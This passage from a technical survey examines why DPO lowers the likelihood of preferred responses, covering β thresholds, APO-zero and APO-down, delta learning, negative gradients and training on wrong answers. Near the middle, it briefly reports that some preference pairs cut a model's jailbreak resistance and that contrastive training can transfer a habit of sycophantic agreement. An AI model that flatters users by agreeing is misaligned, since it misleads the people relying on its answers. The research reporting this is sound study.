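The threshold also depends on β. With β = 10, it drops to 0.83, and A's probability rises slightly to 0.41. With β = 0.1, it rises to 1.84, and the best policy puts nearly all the probability on C. A smaller β weakens the penalty for leaving the reference model, so fewer responses gain probability. The same preferred response can therefore rise with a large β and fall almost to zero with a small one.

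### The same loss with a bad third answer

Now suppose C is a bad answer with a reward of −2, and everything else stays the same. The threshold drops to 0.42. A's reward is now well above it, so the best policy raises A's probability to 0.72, lowers B's to 0.26 and almost eliminates C. The table shows how each policy performs in both cases.

| Policy | A (preferred) | B (rejected) | C (unseen) | Average reward if C is good | Average reward if C is bad |
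|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Best if C is good | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 1.36 | −0.63 |
| Best if C is bad | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

A's reward exceeds B's by the same amount whether C is good or bad, so under the Bradley–Terry model raters prefer A about 73% of the time in both cases. With enough such comparisons, the DPO loss is lowest when the margin is 1, which makes A about 2.7 times as likely as B. Both optimal policies have this ratio (before rounding), so the loss is the same for both when it is computed only on A and B. If C is bad but training produces the policy that is optimal for a good C, the average reward is −0.63, which is lower than the reference model's.

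The KL identity can't distinguish the two cases either. The average implicit reward over the reference model's responses is −0.29 under the policy that suits a good C and −0.42 under the one that suits a bad C. Both averages are negative, even though A falls in one case and rises in the other. Under the identity, the average is negative for any policy that differs from the reference model, including one that has learned to write nonsense.

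*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem as one constraint on two unknown probabilities. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the missing partition function, Z(x). Because Z(x) cancels out of the DPO loss, training doesn't push the model to estimate it well. But Z(x) also sets the threshold for whether a preferred response's likelihood should fall. The argument from the best policy therefore relies on a quantity that DPO doesn't learn from its preference pairs.

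RLHF has part of the same problem, because its reward model must also estimate how good C is from comparisons of A and B. But once the language model starts generating C, RLHF scores C and penalises the model's distance from the reference model. DPO on fixed pairs does neither, so the probability of C depends on how changes to the shared parameters happen to affect it.

### Which objective the loss represents

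The claim that DPO's objective requires the fall assumes that DPO trains the model toward the best policy under the RLHF objective. Whether this is true depends on the data. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, compare DPO with a loss that is minimized by this best policy and uses pairs written by the model being trained. They prove that the two losses differ by extra terms, one of which is zero only if the trained model matches the model that wrote the data. They conclude that DPO on a fixed dataset has a different target.

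Their conclusion needs a qualification, because two different losses can have the same minimum. If the pairs covered every possible response, with enough comparisons of each, DPO's loss would still be lowest at the RLHF optimum, because that policy gives every pair the correct margin regardless of who wrote the responses. This result doesn't carry over to real datasets, which leave out almost all possible responses and so give DPO no comparisons to determine the probability of those responses relative to the preferred one.

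Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, split the DPO loss into a part that uses the raters' choices and a penalty that keeps the model near the reference. The penalty doesn't need preference labels, so in principle it can compare all possible responses, but standard DPO computes it only on the labelled pairs. Guo and colleagues prove that when the penalty covers all possible responses, if an optimum exists, the probability of every unseen response changes by the same factor. The factor is larger for responses that raters favoured on balance and smaller for those they disfavoured.

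In the simplest case, where a prompt has a single pair, this result counts against the fall. The factors must average to one when weighted by the reference model's probabilities, and the preferred response has the largest factor, so it must become more likely. The complete penalty gives this result because it treats unseen responses as neither good nor bad, whereas lowering A in favor of C implies that C is better than A. The fall is therefore right only if better responses exist outside the pairs, and the pairs provide no evidence that they do.

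Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, agree that DPO can be derived from an objective that calls for a fall, but regard this as a defect. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If some unseen response has a reward at least as high as those in the dataset, the best policy for this objective cuts every response in the dataset to at most 1/e, or 37%, of its reference probability. In the three-answer example with a good C, it would lower A to 0.05 and B to 0.02 and give C the remaining 0.93. The ratio of A to B is the same as before, so the DPO loss is also the same.

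One can therefore derive two objectives from the same loss, and A should fall by a different amount under each. Pipano and colleagues call the objective with the restricted penalty conceptually problematic, because a penalty should keep the model near the reference on all responses. Their proof means that minimising the DPO loss doesn't show that a model has reached the RLHF optimum, though they don't claim that DPO must reach its optimum in practice.

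A lower loss doesn't always mean progress towards that optimum either. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives an example with three responses. One model assigns them probabilities of 0.60, 0.07 and 0.33, and another assigns 0.56, 0.43 and 0.01. The first model has a lower DPO loss (0.59 against 0.64), but a slightly lower win rate (0.69 against 0.70), and it is further from the initial model. So even where DPO and RLHF share a best policy, lowering the loss partway through training may worsen both parts of the RLHF objective.

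### How far the fall should go

The KL identity determines the sign of an average, but not its size. In *MaPPO*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example. The prompt asks how long a printer takes to print 200 pages at 17 pages a minute. Both responses correctly answer 12 minutes, and their quality scores are 0.95 and 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO lowered the log-probability of the preferred response from −14.3 to −121.5 and that of the rejected one from −43.4 to −443.2. Lan and colleagues argue that DPO forced a large gap between two almost equally good answers and made both less likely.

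Under the formula for the best policy, a fall of this size is hard to justify when β = 0.1. A drop of 107 in log-probability requires the response's reward to be 10.7 below the threshold. The threshold can't be higher than the best available reward, so some other answer would have to score at least 10.7 more. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters would prefer that answer to the existing correct one by about 45,000 to 1. Such an answer to a simple arithmetic question is hard to imagine. The conclusion depends on β, however, because with β = 0.01 the odds would be only about 3 to 1.

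Finite data helps explain how DPO can overshoot. In the three-answer example, raters compared A and B many times and sometimes preferred B, so the loss had its minimum at a margin of 1. But many datasets contain only one judgement per pair. The win probability that best fits a single judgement is 100%, which corresponds to an infinite difference in reward. The loss for that pair therefore keeps decreasing as the margin widens, and training has no finite optimum to settle at.

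*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) illustrates this with GPT-2 Medium, trained on 100 pairs of conversations. The average log-probability of the preferred responses was −247.2 after one pass over the data, −280.5 after 100 passes and −308.3 after 1,000. Over the same period, the average for the rejected responses fell from −258.9 to −436.9. Developers rarely train for nearly as many as 1,000 passes, so the final figures don't represent normal practice. But the likelihood of the preferred responses was still falling long after the model had separated the pairs.

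A few tokens can account for much of the fall in a response's likelihood, even when most of its tokens change little. Im and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO. Most tokens changed by less than 2.5 in log-probability, but the token that fell furthest in each response typically fell by about 10. This may explain why DPO can improve a model's answers while making the preferred responses much less likely, and it is another reason not to judge a fall by its total size.

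In a follow-up paper, Rafailov and colleagues tested how the fall relates to quality. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and a related method called SLiC, with seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset. As the preferred summaries on held-out prompts became less likely, win rates rose at first, then fell. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a decreasing likelihood isn't necessarily a problem and is even required for improvement.

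The fall is "necessary" mainly because of the identity. A model can't improve without changing, and any change lowers the average log-probability of the reference model's own responses. The initial rise in win rates is good evidence that displacement and improvement can occur together, but it doesn't show that displacement causes the improvement. The later decline in win rates matches a warning in *From r to Q* that, after SFT on the preferred responses, DPO lowers the likelihood of all the data in favour of extrapolated responses, which could cause over-fitting. The follow-up paper also found probability moving to responses outside the data in a small artificial task.

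## The argument that preferred responses may be worse than what the model already writes

A preference label compares two responses with each other, but not with what the model would have written. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that whether training makes a preferred response more or less likely should depend on how it compares with what the model already writes. Suppose a model usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10, and in one training pair an 8/10 answer is preferred to a 6/10 one. The label is correct, but making the 8/10 answer more likely may make the model worse.

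The argument resembles the one about the β log Z threshold but is easier to check, because a developer can compare the preferred responses with samples from the model. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did a rough version of this check for UltraFeedback. About 80% of its preferred responses came from models ranked below Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes. This figure probably overstates the problem, because the preferred response is usually the best of several candidates, and a weaker model's best answer can be better than a stronger model's typical one.

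The effect on quality also depends on which answers lose probability. Raising the probability of the 8/10 answer makes the model worse if that probability comes from 9/10 answers, but better if it comes from 6/10 answers.

### APO-zero and APO-down

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose choosing the direction in advance. Their method, Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), has two main versions. Writing r⁺ and r⁻ for the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, the losses are

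APO-zero: L = −σ(r⁺) + σ(r⁻),

APO-down: L = σ(r⁺) − σ(r⁺ − r⁻).

APO-zero raises the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the reference model and lowers that of the rejected response. It suits cases where the preferred responses are better than the model's own. APO-down lowers the likelihood of both responses, but lowers the rejected one's more. It suits cases where the preferred responses are worse than the model's own.

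APO-zero scales its push on each response by the slope of σ at that response's implicit reward. The slope is 0.25 at zero and shrinks on either side. Both implicit rewards are zero at the start of training, so APO-zero pushes the preferred response up and the rejected response down equally hard. Its first step therefore has the same direction as DPO's, and overlapping gradients can lower the preferred response in the same way. Once the rejected response has an implicit reward of −3, the push on it has shrunk to 0.045, while a preferred response still near zero gets an upward push of about 0.25. DPO, by contrast, would have weakened both pushes equally. But if the preferred response has also dropped to −3, its upward push is just as weak. APO-zero therefore makes a fall in the preferred response less likely but doesn't rule it out.

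APO-down starts with no net push on the preferred response, because its two terms cancel. As the margin widens, the term that raises the preferred response weakens, so the net push becomes downward. When the margin is 2 and the preferred response's implicit reward is still zero, that push is 0.145. It vanishes only when the preferred response's implicit reward is as far below zero as the margin is above it, and by then the rejected response's implicit reward has fallen twice as far.

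### Which version worked on which data

To test their prediction, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets built from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. After each of 18 passes over the data, they tested the model on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The model had scored 41.45% before training. The table gives the change from that score, in percentage points, for the best checkpoint and then the average over all 18.

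| Training pairs | Preferred responses, compared with the model's own | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy pairs from UltraFeedback | Mostly from weaker models | +1.10 / −0.74 | +0.80 / −1.99 | +2.70 / +0.64 |
| On-policy pairs, judged by GPT-4 Turbo | Slightly better | +4.00 / +0.56 | +4.65 / +0.02 | +3.65 / +1.60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision over the model's original | Better | +0.55 / −1.68 | +7.65 / +2.93 | −1.05 / −5.22 |
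| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer over the model's | Better | −5.00 / −6.94 | −1.70 / −2.72 | −6.50 / −12.51 |

The off-policy results support the argument, since APO-down did best where the preferred responses mostly came from weaker models. Its advantage was smaller on a later version of the benchmark, where the best checkpoints of APO-down and APO-zero gained 4.80 and 4.65 points, although their average gains still differed widely (3.52 against 1.26). On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, DPO did slightly better than APO-down on this dataset.

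The revised answers give much clearer evidence, and it favors raising the likelihood of preferred responses, not lowering it. GPT-4 Turbo had improved each of the model's answers while changing as little as possible, so the preferred responses were better than the model's own. Raising their likelihood gave the best result in the study, and lowering it made the model worse.

With on-policy pairs, APO-zero had the best single checkpoint, but APO-down had the better average and gained more on AlpacaEval 2 (7.63 points against 5.51). This is unsurprising if the preferred responses were only slightly better than the model's typical output.

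Whether training raises or lowers the likelihood of preferred responses can't explain the last row. GPT-4 Turbo's own answers were also better than the model's, yet even APO-zero lowered the score, while SFT on the same answers raised it by up to 2.45 points. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues think this happened because two independently written answers differ in many ways unrelated to quality, and preference training exploits all of them. The results were also erratic. On the later version of the benchmark, APO-down gained 1.65 points at its best checkpoint, while APO-zero lost 4.85.

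On held-out pairs, DPO's implicit rewards were high at first, like APO-zero's, and then dropped during training, like APO-down's. Its benchmark scores also followed APO-down's most closely. DPO therefore tends to lower the likelihood of preferred responses whether or not they are worse than what the model already writes. This may have done little harm on the UltraFeedback pairs, but on the revised answers DPO's best checkpoint scored 7.1 points below APO-zero's.

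### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that preference data can improve a model even when the preferred responses are worse than what the model already writes. They propose that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses, the "delta", even when SFT on the preferred response alone would have no effect or make the model worse.

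They first removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. In a separate experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers over those of the 3B model. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Model trained | Training pairs | Before | SFT on preferred responses | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Weak UltraFeedback responses | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
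| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Weak UltraFeedback responses | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Its own answers over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

Reversing the last set of pairs, so that the 3B model's answers became the preferred ones, lowered the score to 63.2. The gain therefore depended on which model's answers were preferred and did not come from preference training in general.

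The main experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Geng and colleagues trained it with DPO to prefer answers from the 3B version of Qwen 2.5 over those from the 1.5B version. Its average rose to 63.4, compared with 63.0 when trained on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much larger models and on GPT-4o as a judge. The 3B Qwen model scored 57.5, so it was about as good as the model it helped to train. DPO also helped when the preferred answers came from clearly weaker models. Preferring answers from a Llama model that scored 55.5 over those from its 1B version raised the average to 61.1. Preferring answers from the 1.5B Qwen model, which scored only 45.8, over those from a 0.5B model raised it to 59.3. SFT helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than Tülu-3-8B-SFT.

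A simpler experiment shows how far a model can extrapolate from the difference between preferred and rejected responses. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings when asked to include some. After SFT on responses with three headings, it averaged 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings over two taught it to write more headings, but not when to stop, and it averaged 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading.

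### Whether the fall causes the gain

These results would support displacement more directly if Geng and colleagues had shown that the preferred responses became less likely in the successful runs, but they report likelihoods only for two failures. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on all 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, always preferring the larger model's answer. Only two pairings made it worse, those that preferred the 72B model's answers over the 32B or the 14B model's. In both, the preferred and rejected responses became less likely. Geng and colleagues suggest that this did harm in these cases because both responses were much better than the model's own, so DPO taught it to avoid good behaviour.

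Delta learning therefore shows that a model can learn from differences between weak responses, but not that it improves because the preferred responses become less likely. Those responses may have become more likely in the successful runs. Researchers could test this directly by repeating the runs with a likelihood anchor and checking whether the model still improves as much.

The accompanying proof doesn't settle the matter either. It concerns logistic regression, in which a student classifier chooses between two labels and learns to prefer one teacher's labels over a weaker teacher's. Let θ_c and θ_r be the parameters of the better and the worse teacher, scaled to length one. On average, each training step moves the student in the direction

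θ_c − θ_r.

Because θ_c is closer in direction to the ideal parameters, the difference between the teachers' parameters points partly towards the ideal, even if both teachers are less accurate than the student. The teachers' errors could cancel this benefit by reinforcing the student's, but this rarely happens with many parameters, because randomly chosen errors are then nearly at right angles to each other. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% improve a student that is 80% accurate. But the proof assumes only two possible labels, which can't both lose probability, so it covers learning from differences without displacement.

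### Later models and conflicting results

Developers of open models soon adopted both ideas. *Olmo 3* reports that its reasoning model, already trained with SFT, got worse after more SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B. DPO on data that paired such answers with much worse ones produced the gains described earlier. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an open model trained with APO on about a billion tokens of preference data. Its pairs also came from the 32B and 0.6B versions of Qwen3, a set-up inspired by an earlier open model, SmolLM3.

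*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) uses APO-zero specifically to avoid displacement. The paper trains models to use shorter expressions as a conversation goes on. Its preferred and rejected responses may differ by a single noun phrase, and such near-identical pairs are a known cause of falling likelihoods.

Evidence on delta learning has become more mixed. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) extends it to mathematical reasoning, where pairs that preferred a 7B model's answers over a 3B model's improved the trained model about as much as pairs written by the far stronger DeepSeek-R1 and checked for correctness. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that 7B-over-3B pairs from one family of search models failed to improve a stronger student. It also checks how reliably model size identifies the better answer. In most of its pairs both answers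 were wrong, so correctness could not show which was better. When only one answer was correct, it came from the larger model in about 66% of reasoning pairs and 85% to 89% of search pairs.

The strongest challenge comes from Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. When one model writes every preferred response and another writes every rejected one, the trained model can learn to tell them apart by style. Suppose a feature such as bullet points appears in a share p_c of preferred responses and p_r of rejected ones. Anyone who sees only that feature can guess the label with accuracy

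1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2.

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, this accuracy is 75%, regardless of how many pairs the dataset has. When many different models write the responses, the stylistic differences partly cancel out.

Curci and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on its original preference data, which came from many models and an AI judge, and its average on four benchmarks rose by 4.80 points. When single pairs of models wrote the responses to the same prompts, the average fell by 0.14 points. By contrast, Geng and colleagues raised the score of the larger OLMo-2-7B-SFT from 50.0 to 55.0 with responses from one pair of Qwen models, slightly more than its original data did. The two groups trained different models and mostly used different pairs to write the responses, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear. Curci and colleagues also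 found that drawing responses from more models, even without a judge, recovered some of the lost performance for most of the models they tested.

Pairs can also differ in ways that developers don't want a model to learn. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, the model trained on the 3B-over-1.5B Qwen pairs refused direct harmful requests about as often as before. But its average score for resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The 3B Qwen model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B one, so on this measure the preferred responses came from the worse model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that such pairs can also pass on a habit of agreeing with the user, even when their content is neutral.

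### When DPO itself pushes a response down

The argument so far concerns what should happen to a mediocre preferred response. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a theorem about what DPO does to it. The theorem compares two win rates for a response y:

- The true win rate is the average probability that raters prefer y to the responses paired with it.
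- The implied win rate is the average of σ(r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′)) over the same opponents y′, which is how often y should win according to the model's implicit rewards.

One training step makes a response more likely if its true win rate is higher than the win rate implied by the model's implicit rewards, and less likely if its true win rate is lower. For a small step, the change is proportional to the gap between the two rates. At the start of training, all implicit rewards are zero, so every implied win rate is 50%, and any response that wins more than half its comparisons should become more likely.

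Whether DPO raises or lowers an answer's likelihood can therefore depend on which answers it is compared with. If we treat the scores in the example as Bradley–Terry rewards, an 8/10 answer beats a 6/10 answer with probability σ(2), or 88%, but beats a 9/10 answer with probability σ(−1), or 27%. In an off-policy dataset that mostly pairs the 8/10 answer with 6/10 answers, DPO raises its likelihood, even if the model already writes better ones. If the 8/10 answer is paired with the model's own 9/10 answers instead, DPO lowers its likelihood. On-policy pairs thus supply the comparison that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say is missing.

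The case for lowering the likelihood of preferred responses is also weaker with on-policy pairs. When the model writes both responses and a reliable judge picks the better one, the preferred response is on average better than the model's typical output, though it may still lie below the β log Z threshold. The argument is strongest for off-policy pairs from weaker models, such as those in many older datasets reused to train newer models.

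The theorem does not explain why preferred responses become less likely in practice. Most responses appear in only one pair, so a preferred response has won 100% of its recorded comparisons. Because its implied win rate is always below 100%, the theorem predicts that its likelihood will rise, whatever its quality. Kim and colleagues saw this happen after one training step on a single pair, but after a step on many pairs, a large share of the preferred responses became less likely. They attribute this to similarities in meaning between responses, which the theorem omits because it assumes that each response can be adjusted separately. Even for a single pair, the prediction holds only approximately, since Razin and colleagues saw preferred answers become less likely during longer runs on one prompt. If Kim and colleagues are right, the drop is a side effect of shared parameters and is not evidence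 that the preferred response is mediocre.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether improving the preferred responses helps. Starting from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, they replaced the preferred responses in UltraFeedback with the model's own best samples, as ranked by a reward model. The resulting model won 52.7% of comparisons against one trained on the original pairs. After a second round with fresh samples from the improved model, it won 58.6%.

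### Correct and expert-written responses

The argument doesn't apply when the preferred response is better than what the model usually writes. If a model often gets a mathematics problem wrong and the preferred response solves it, quality is no reason to make that solution less likely, unless the probability goes to other correct solutions. The same is true of an expert's answer to a question the model handles badly. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) describes APO-zero as a method for cases where the preferred responses are good examples to learn from.

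An answer that would improve a weak model may be worse than what a stronger model already writes. For a given model, a single dataset can contain some preferred responses that are better than the model's own and some that are worse, and then neither APO-zero nor APO-down suits every pair. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest scoring each pair with a reward model before training to decide whether to raise or lower the likelihood of its preferred response, but they leave this to future work.

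## The argument that models learn by pushing down bad responses

Training a model to imitate good answers doesn't necessarily stop it from writing bad ones. Some researchers therefore argue that much of the benefit of preference training comes from making rejected responses less likely. They see some loss of likelihood for similar preferred responses as a side effect. Part of the evidence comes from DPO and closely related methods. The rest is an analogy from reinforcement learning, where the model keeps writing new answers during training.

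### Where the removed probability goes

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when training pushes down one token of a wrong answer. The other tokens' logits rise in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose a model is about to write the answer to a sum, the correct answer is 4, and training pushes down "6" by a step of size 2.

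| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (wrong, pushed down) | 0.50 | −1.0 | 0.19 |
| 4 (correct) | 0.30 | +0.6 | 0.55 |
| 5 (wrong) | 0.15 | +0.3 | 0.20 |
| All others, treated as one token | 0.05 | +0.1 | 0.06 |

The correct answer gains the most probability because it was already the most likely alternative. If "5" had started at 0.30 and "4" at 0.15, the same step would have made "5" the most likely answer. Pushing down the rejected answer doesn't show the model which alternative is right, so it helps only when the model's second choice is better than its first.

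The same rule produces the squeezing effect when the pushed-down token is already unlikely. For a small step, a token v gains probability only if

π(v) > Σ π(u)² − π(y)(1 − π(y)),

where y is the pushed-down token and the sum runs over all the others. In the table, the right-hand side is negative, so every alternative gains. This is always the case when y holds at least half the probability. In the earlier squeezing example, y had a probability of 0.01 and the right-hand side was 0.65, so only the token at 0.80 gained. Pushing down a mistake that the model often makes therefore spreads probability over the alternatives, while pushing down an answer it almost never gives concentrates probability on its favourite.

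Zhu and colleagues also point out that the push on a token shrinks as its probability approaches one. Wrong answers contain many tokens with probabilities near one, such as those that follow ordinary grammar, and penalizing the whole answer barely changes these probabilities.

### DPO compared with imitation

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses "negative gradient" to mean any part of a training update that lowers the likelihood of particular responses. DPO, IPO and most reinforcement learning methods have one. SFT on the preferred responses doesn't, and neither does best-of-N training, which imitates the highest-scoring of several responses.

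The first comparison of these methods used an artificial task with ten-token responses and a known reward. IPO found better policies than the methods that only raise likelihoods, especially when the best responses were rare under the reference model. Adding a penalty on rejected responses to best-of-N training closed most of the gap. This is the most direct evidence that pushing down rejected responses helped, because nothing else in the method changed.

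The pattern was similar in language models. When the preferred responses were shorter ones, which the reference model seldom wrote, DPO shortened responses much more than SFT did. When the preferred responses were of about average length, the two methods performed similarly. On ordinary preference data, DPO also raised scores from a separate reward model more than SFT did, both for Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm and for Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback.

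DPO made preferred responses less likely in the Pythia run and more likely in the Mistral run, but it outperformed SFT in both. Its advantage therefore doesn't depend on displacement. SFT trained only on preferred responses, yet it made both preferred and rejected responses more likely in both models.

Tajwar and colleagues think the directions differed because the UltraFeedback responses were less alike and Mistral was the larger model. The two runs also used different data and starting points, so comparing them can't separate these causes. In the artificial task, changing only the number of prompts could change the direction. The preferred responses gained likelihood when there were few prompts and lost it when there were many, with the probability going to responses outside the data. Tajwar and colleagues say such extrapolation can produce good or bad responses.

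They also prove that adding a downward push on rejected responses can make the preferred responses more likely than an upward push alone would. The proof requires the gradients of preferred and rejected responses to have an inner product of zero or less on average. Displacement occurs when that inner product is large and positive, so the theorem doesn't cover the disputed cases. In those cases, any benefit from the downward push has to come from its effect on other responses.

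### Near misses

The most informative rejected responses may be the ones that cause the most displacement. Hamdan and Yuret (2025) studied multiple-choice questions, using a model that scores answers by a ratio of likelihoods, in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* During one critical phase of training, adding wrong answers improved accuracy much more per example than SFT on correct answers did, and plausible wrong answers had the largest effect. SFT on correct answers alone did not make plausible wrong answers much less likely. The experiments only tested choosing between given answers, so they don't show what a model would write after such training.

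*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning by training a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, then using them as negative examples. But these answers resemble correct ones, so lowering their likelihood will probably lower the likelihood of correct answers too.

A model can learn from small differences between responses without making the better one less likely. When GPT-4 Turbo lightly revised a model's answers, each answer and its revision also formed a pair of very similar responses. Training on these pairs with APO-zero improved the model far more than training with DPO did.

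### Training on rejected responses alone

If the downward push does most of the work, the preferred responses should be dispensable. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, tested this on safety data, where they found that many human-preferred responses were themselves harmful. They trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, on about 14,000 prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Their method, D²O, keeps the human-labelled rejected responses and replaces each preferred response with 11 responses written by the model itself. In these experiments, its loss was

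L = −log σ( average of r̂(x, yᵢ) − r̂(x, y⁻) ),

where the average runs over those 11 responses yᵢ. This is the DPO loss with an average in place of the preferred response, so the results bear closely on DPO.

The table gives each model's harmfulness and helpfulness scores, which come from two reward models, and its win rate against the original Alpaca according to GPT-4.

| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Win rate |
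|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Lowering the likelihood of rejected responses directly | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| DPO loss with the preferred response removed | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| DPO on the human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| DPO preferring the model's own responses | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |

Removing the preferred responses from DPO hardly changed the result, which suggests that on this dataset nearly all of DPO's benefit came from the rejected responses. Directly lowering the likelihood of rejected responses worked much worse. Unlike this direct method, the DPO loss pushes a response down less strongly as it becomes less likely.

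The best results still required raising the likelihood of some responses. For D²O, the model generated these responses from prompts that included moral instructions, which made its answers less harmful than usual. When Duan and colleagues removed the instructions, harmfulness returned to 1.09 and the win rate dropped to 21.8%. D²O therefore does not need human-labelled preferred responses, but it still relies on examples of better behaviour.

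### The quality of preferred and rejected responses

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about which half of the pair matters. They assume that the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two distributions, π⁺ and π⁻, and prove that the policy with the lowest DPO loss is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × ( π⁺(y | x) / π⁻(y | x) )^(1/β).

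If β is 1 and the reference model generates the rejected responses, this policy is π⁺, the source of the preferred responses. Changing π⁻ on responses that π⁺ almost never produces also makes little difference to the policy, because the ratio stays close to zero for those responses. So a rejected response can become much worse without changing what the model should learn.

To test this, Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT with DPO. They used a reward model to sort five responses to each prompt into tiers from best to worst, then varied either the preferred or the rejected response while keeping the other fixed. These are the UltraFeedback results, with AlpacaEval 2 scores corrected for response length.

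| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the initial SFT | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 |
| DPO, best over high | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 |
| DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 |
| DPO, low over worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 |
| More SFT on the best responses | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 |
| DPO, best over the model's own current responses | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 |

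Raising the quality of the preferred response from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while lowering the quality of the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9. Pan and colleagues also kept the preferred responses identical and widened the quality gap by using worse rejected ones, which added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Improving the preferred responses while keeping the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7.

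The last two rows are close because the downward pushes on the model's own responses cancel on average when β is small. The gradient of log π(y | x), averaged over responses the model itself generates, is exactly zero because the probabilities of all responses must add up to one. With a small β, DPO gives every pair nearly the same weight early in training, so the weighting barely changes this average. DPO is then approximately SFT on the preferred responses, plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

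These results show that using a worse rejected response adds little, but they don't show that pushing it down has no effect. SFT on the best responses almost matched best-over-worst DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but DPO with the same preferred responses scored 3.2 points higher on MMLU, 3.3 higher on IFEval and 5.1 higher on TruthfulQA. Even DPO on pairs of low-quality and worst responses doubled the initial AlpacaEval 2 score.

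The disagreement with Duan and colleagues probably comes from differences in the data. The best responses in Pan and colleagues' experiments were good enough for SFT alone to produce most of the gain, whereas many preferred responses in the safety data were poor examples to imitate. Delta learning fits this pattern too, because DPO helped even with preferred responses that made the model worse when used for SFT. Pushing down bad responses seems to matter most when the data contains few responses worth imitating.

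### Reinforcement learning from wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues report the most striking results from pushing down bad responses, though they used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards instead of DPO. In this method, a program checks each final answer and gives it +1 or −1. The model wrote eight answers to each of 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. They trained one version only on the correct answers and another only on the wrong ones.

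They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 shows whether the model can find a solution in 256 attempts. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and includes two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, for comparison.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
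|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
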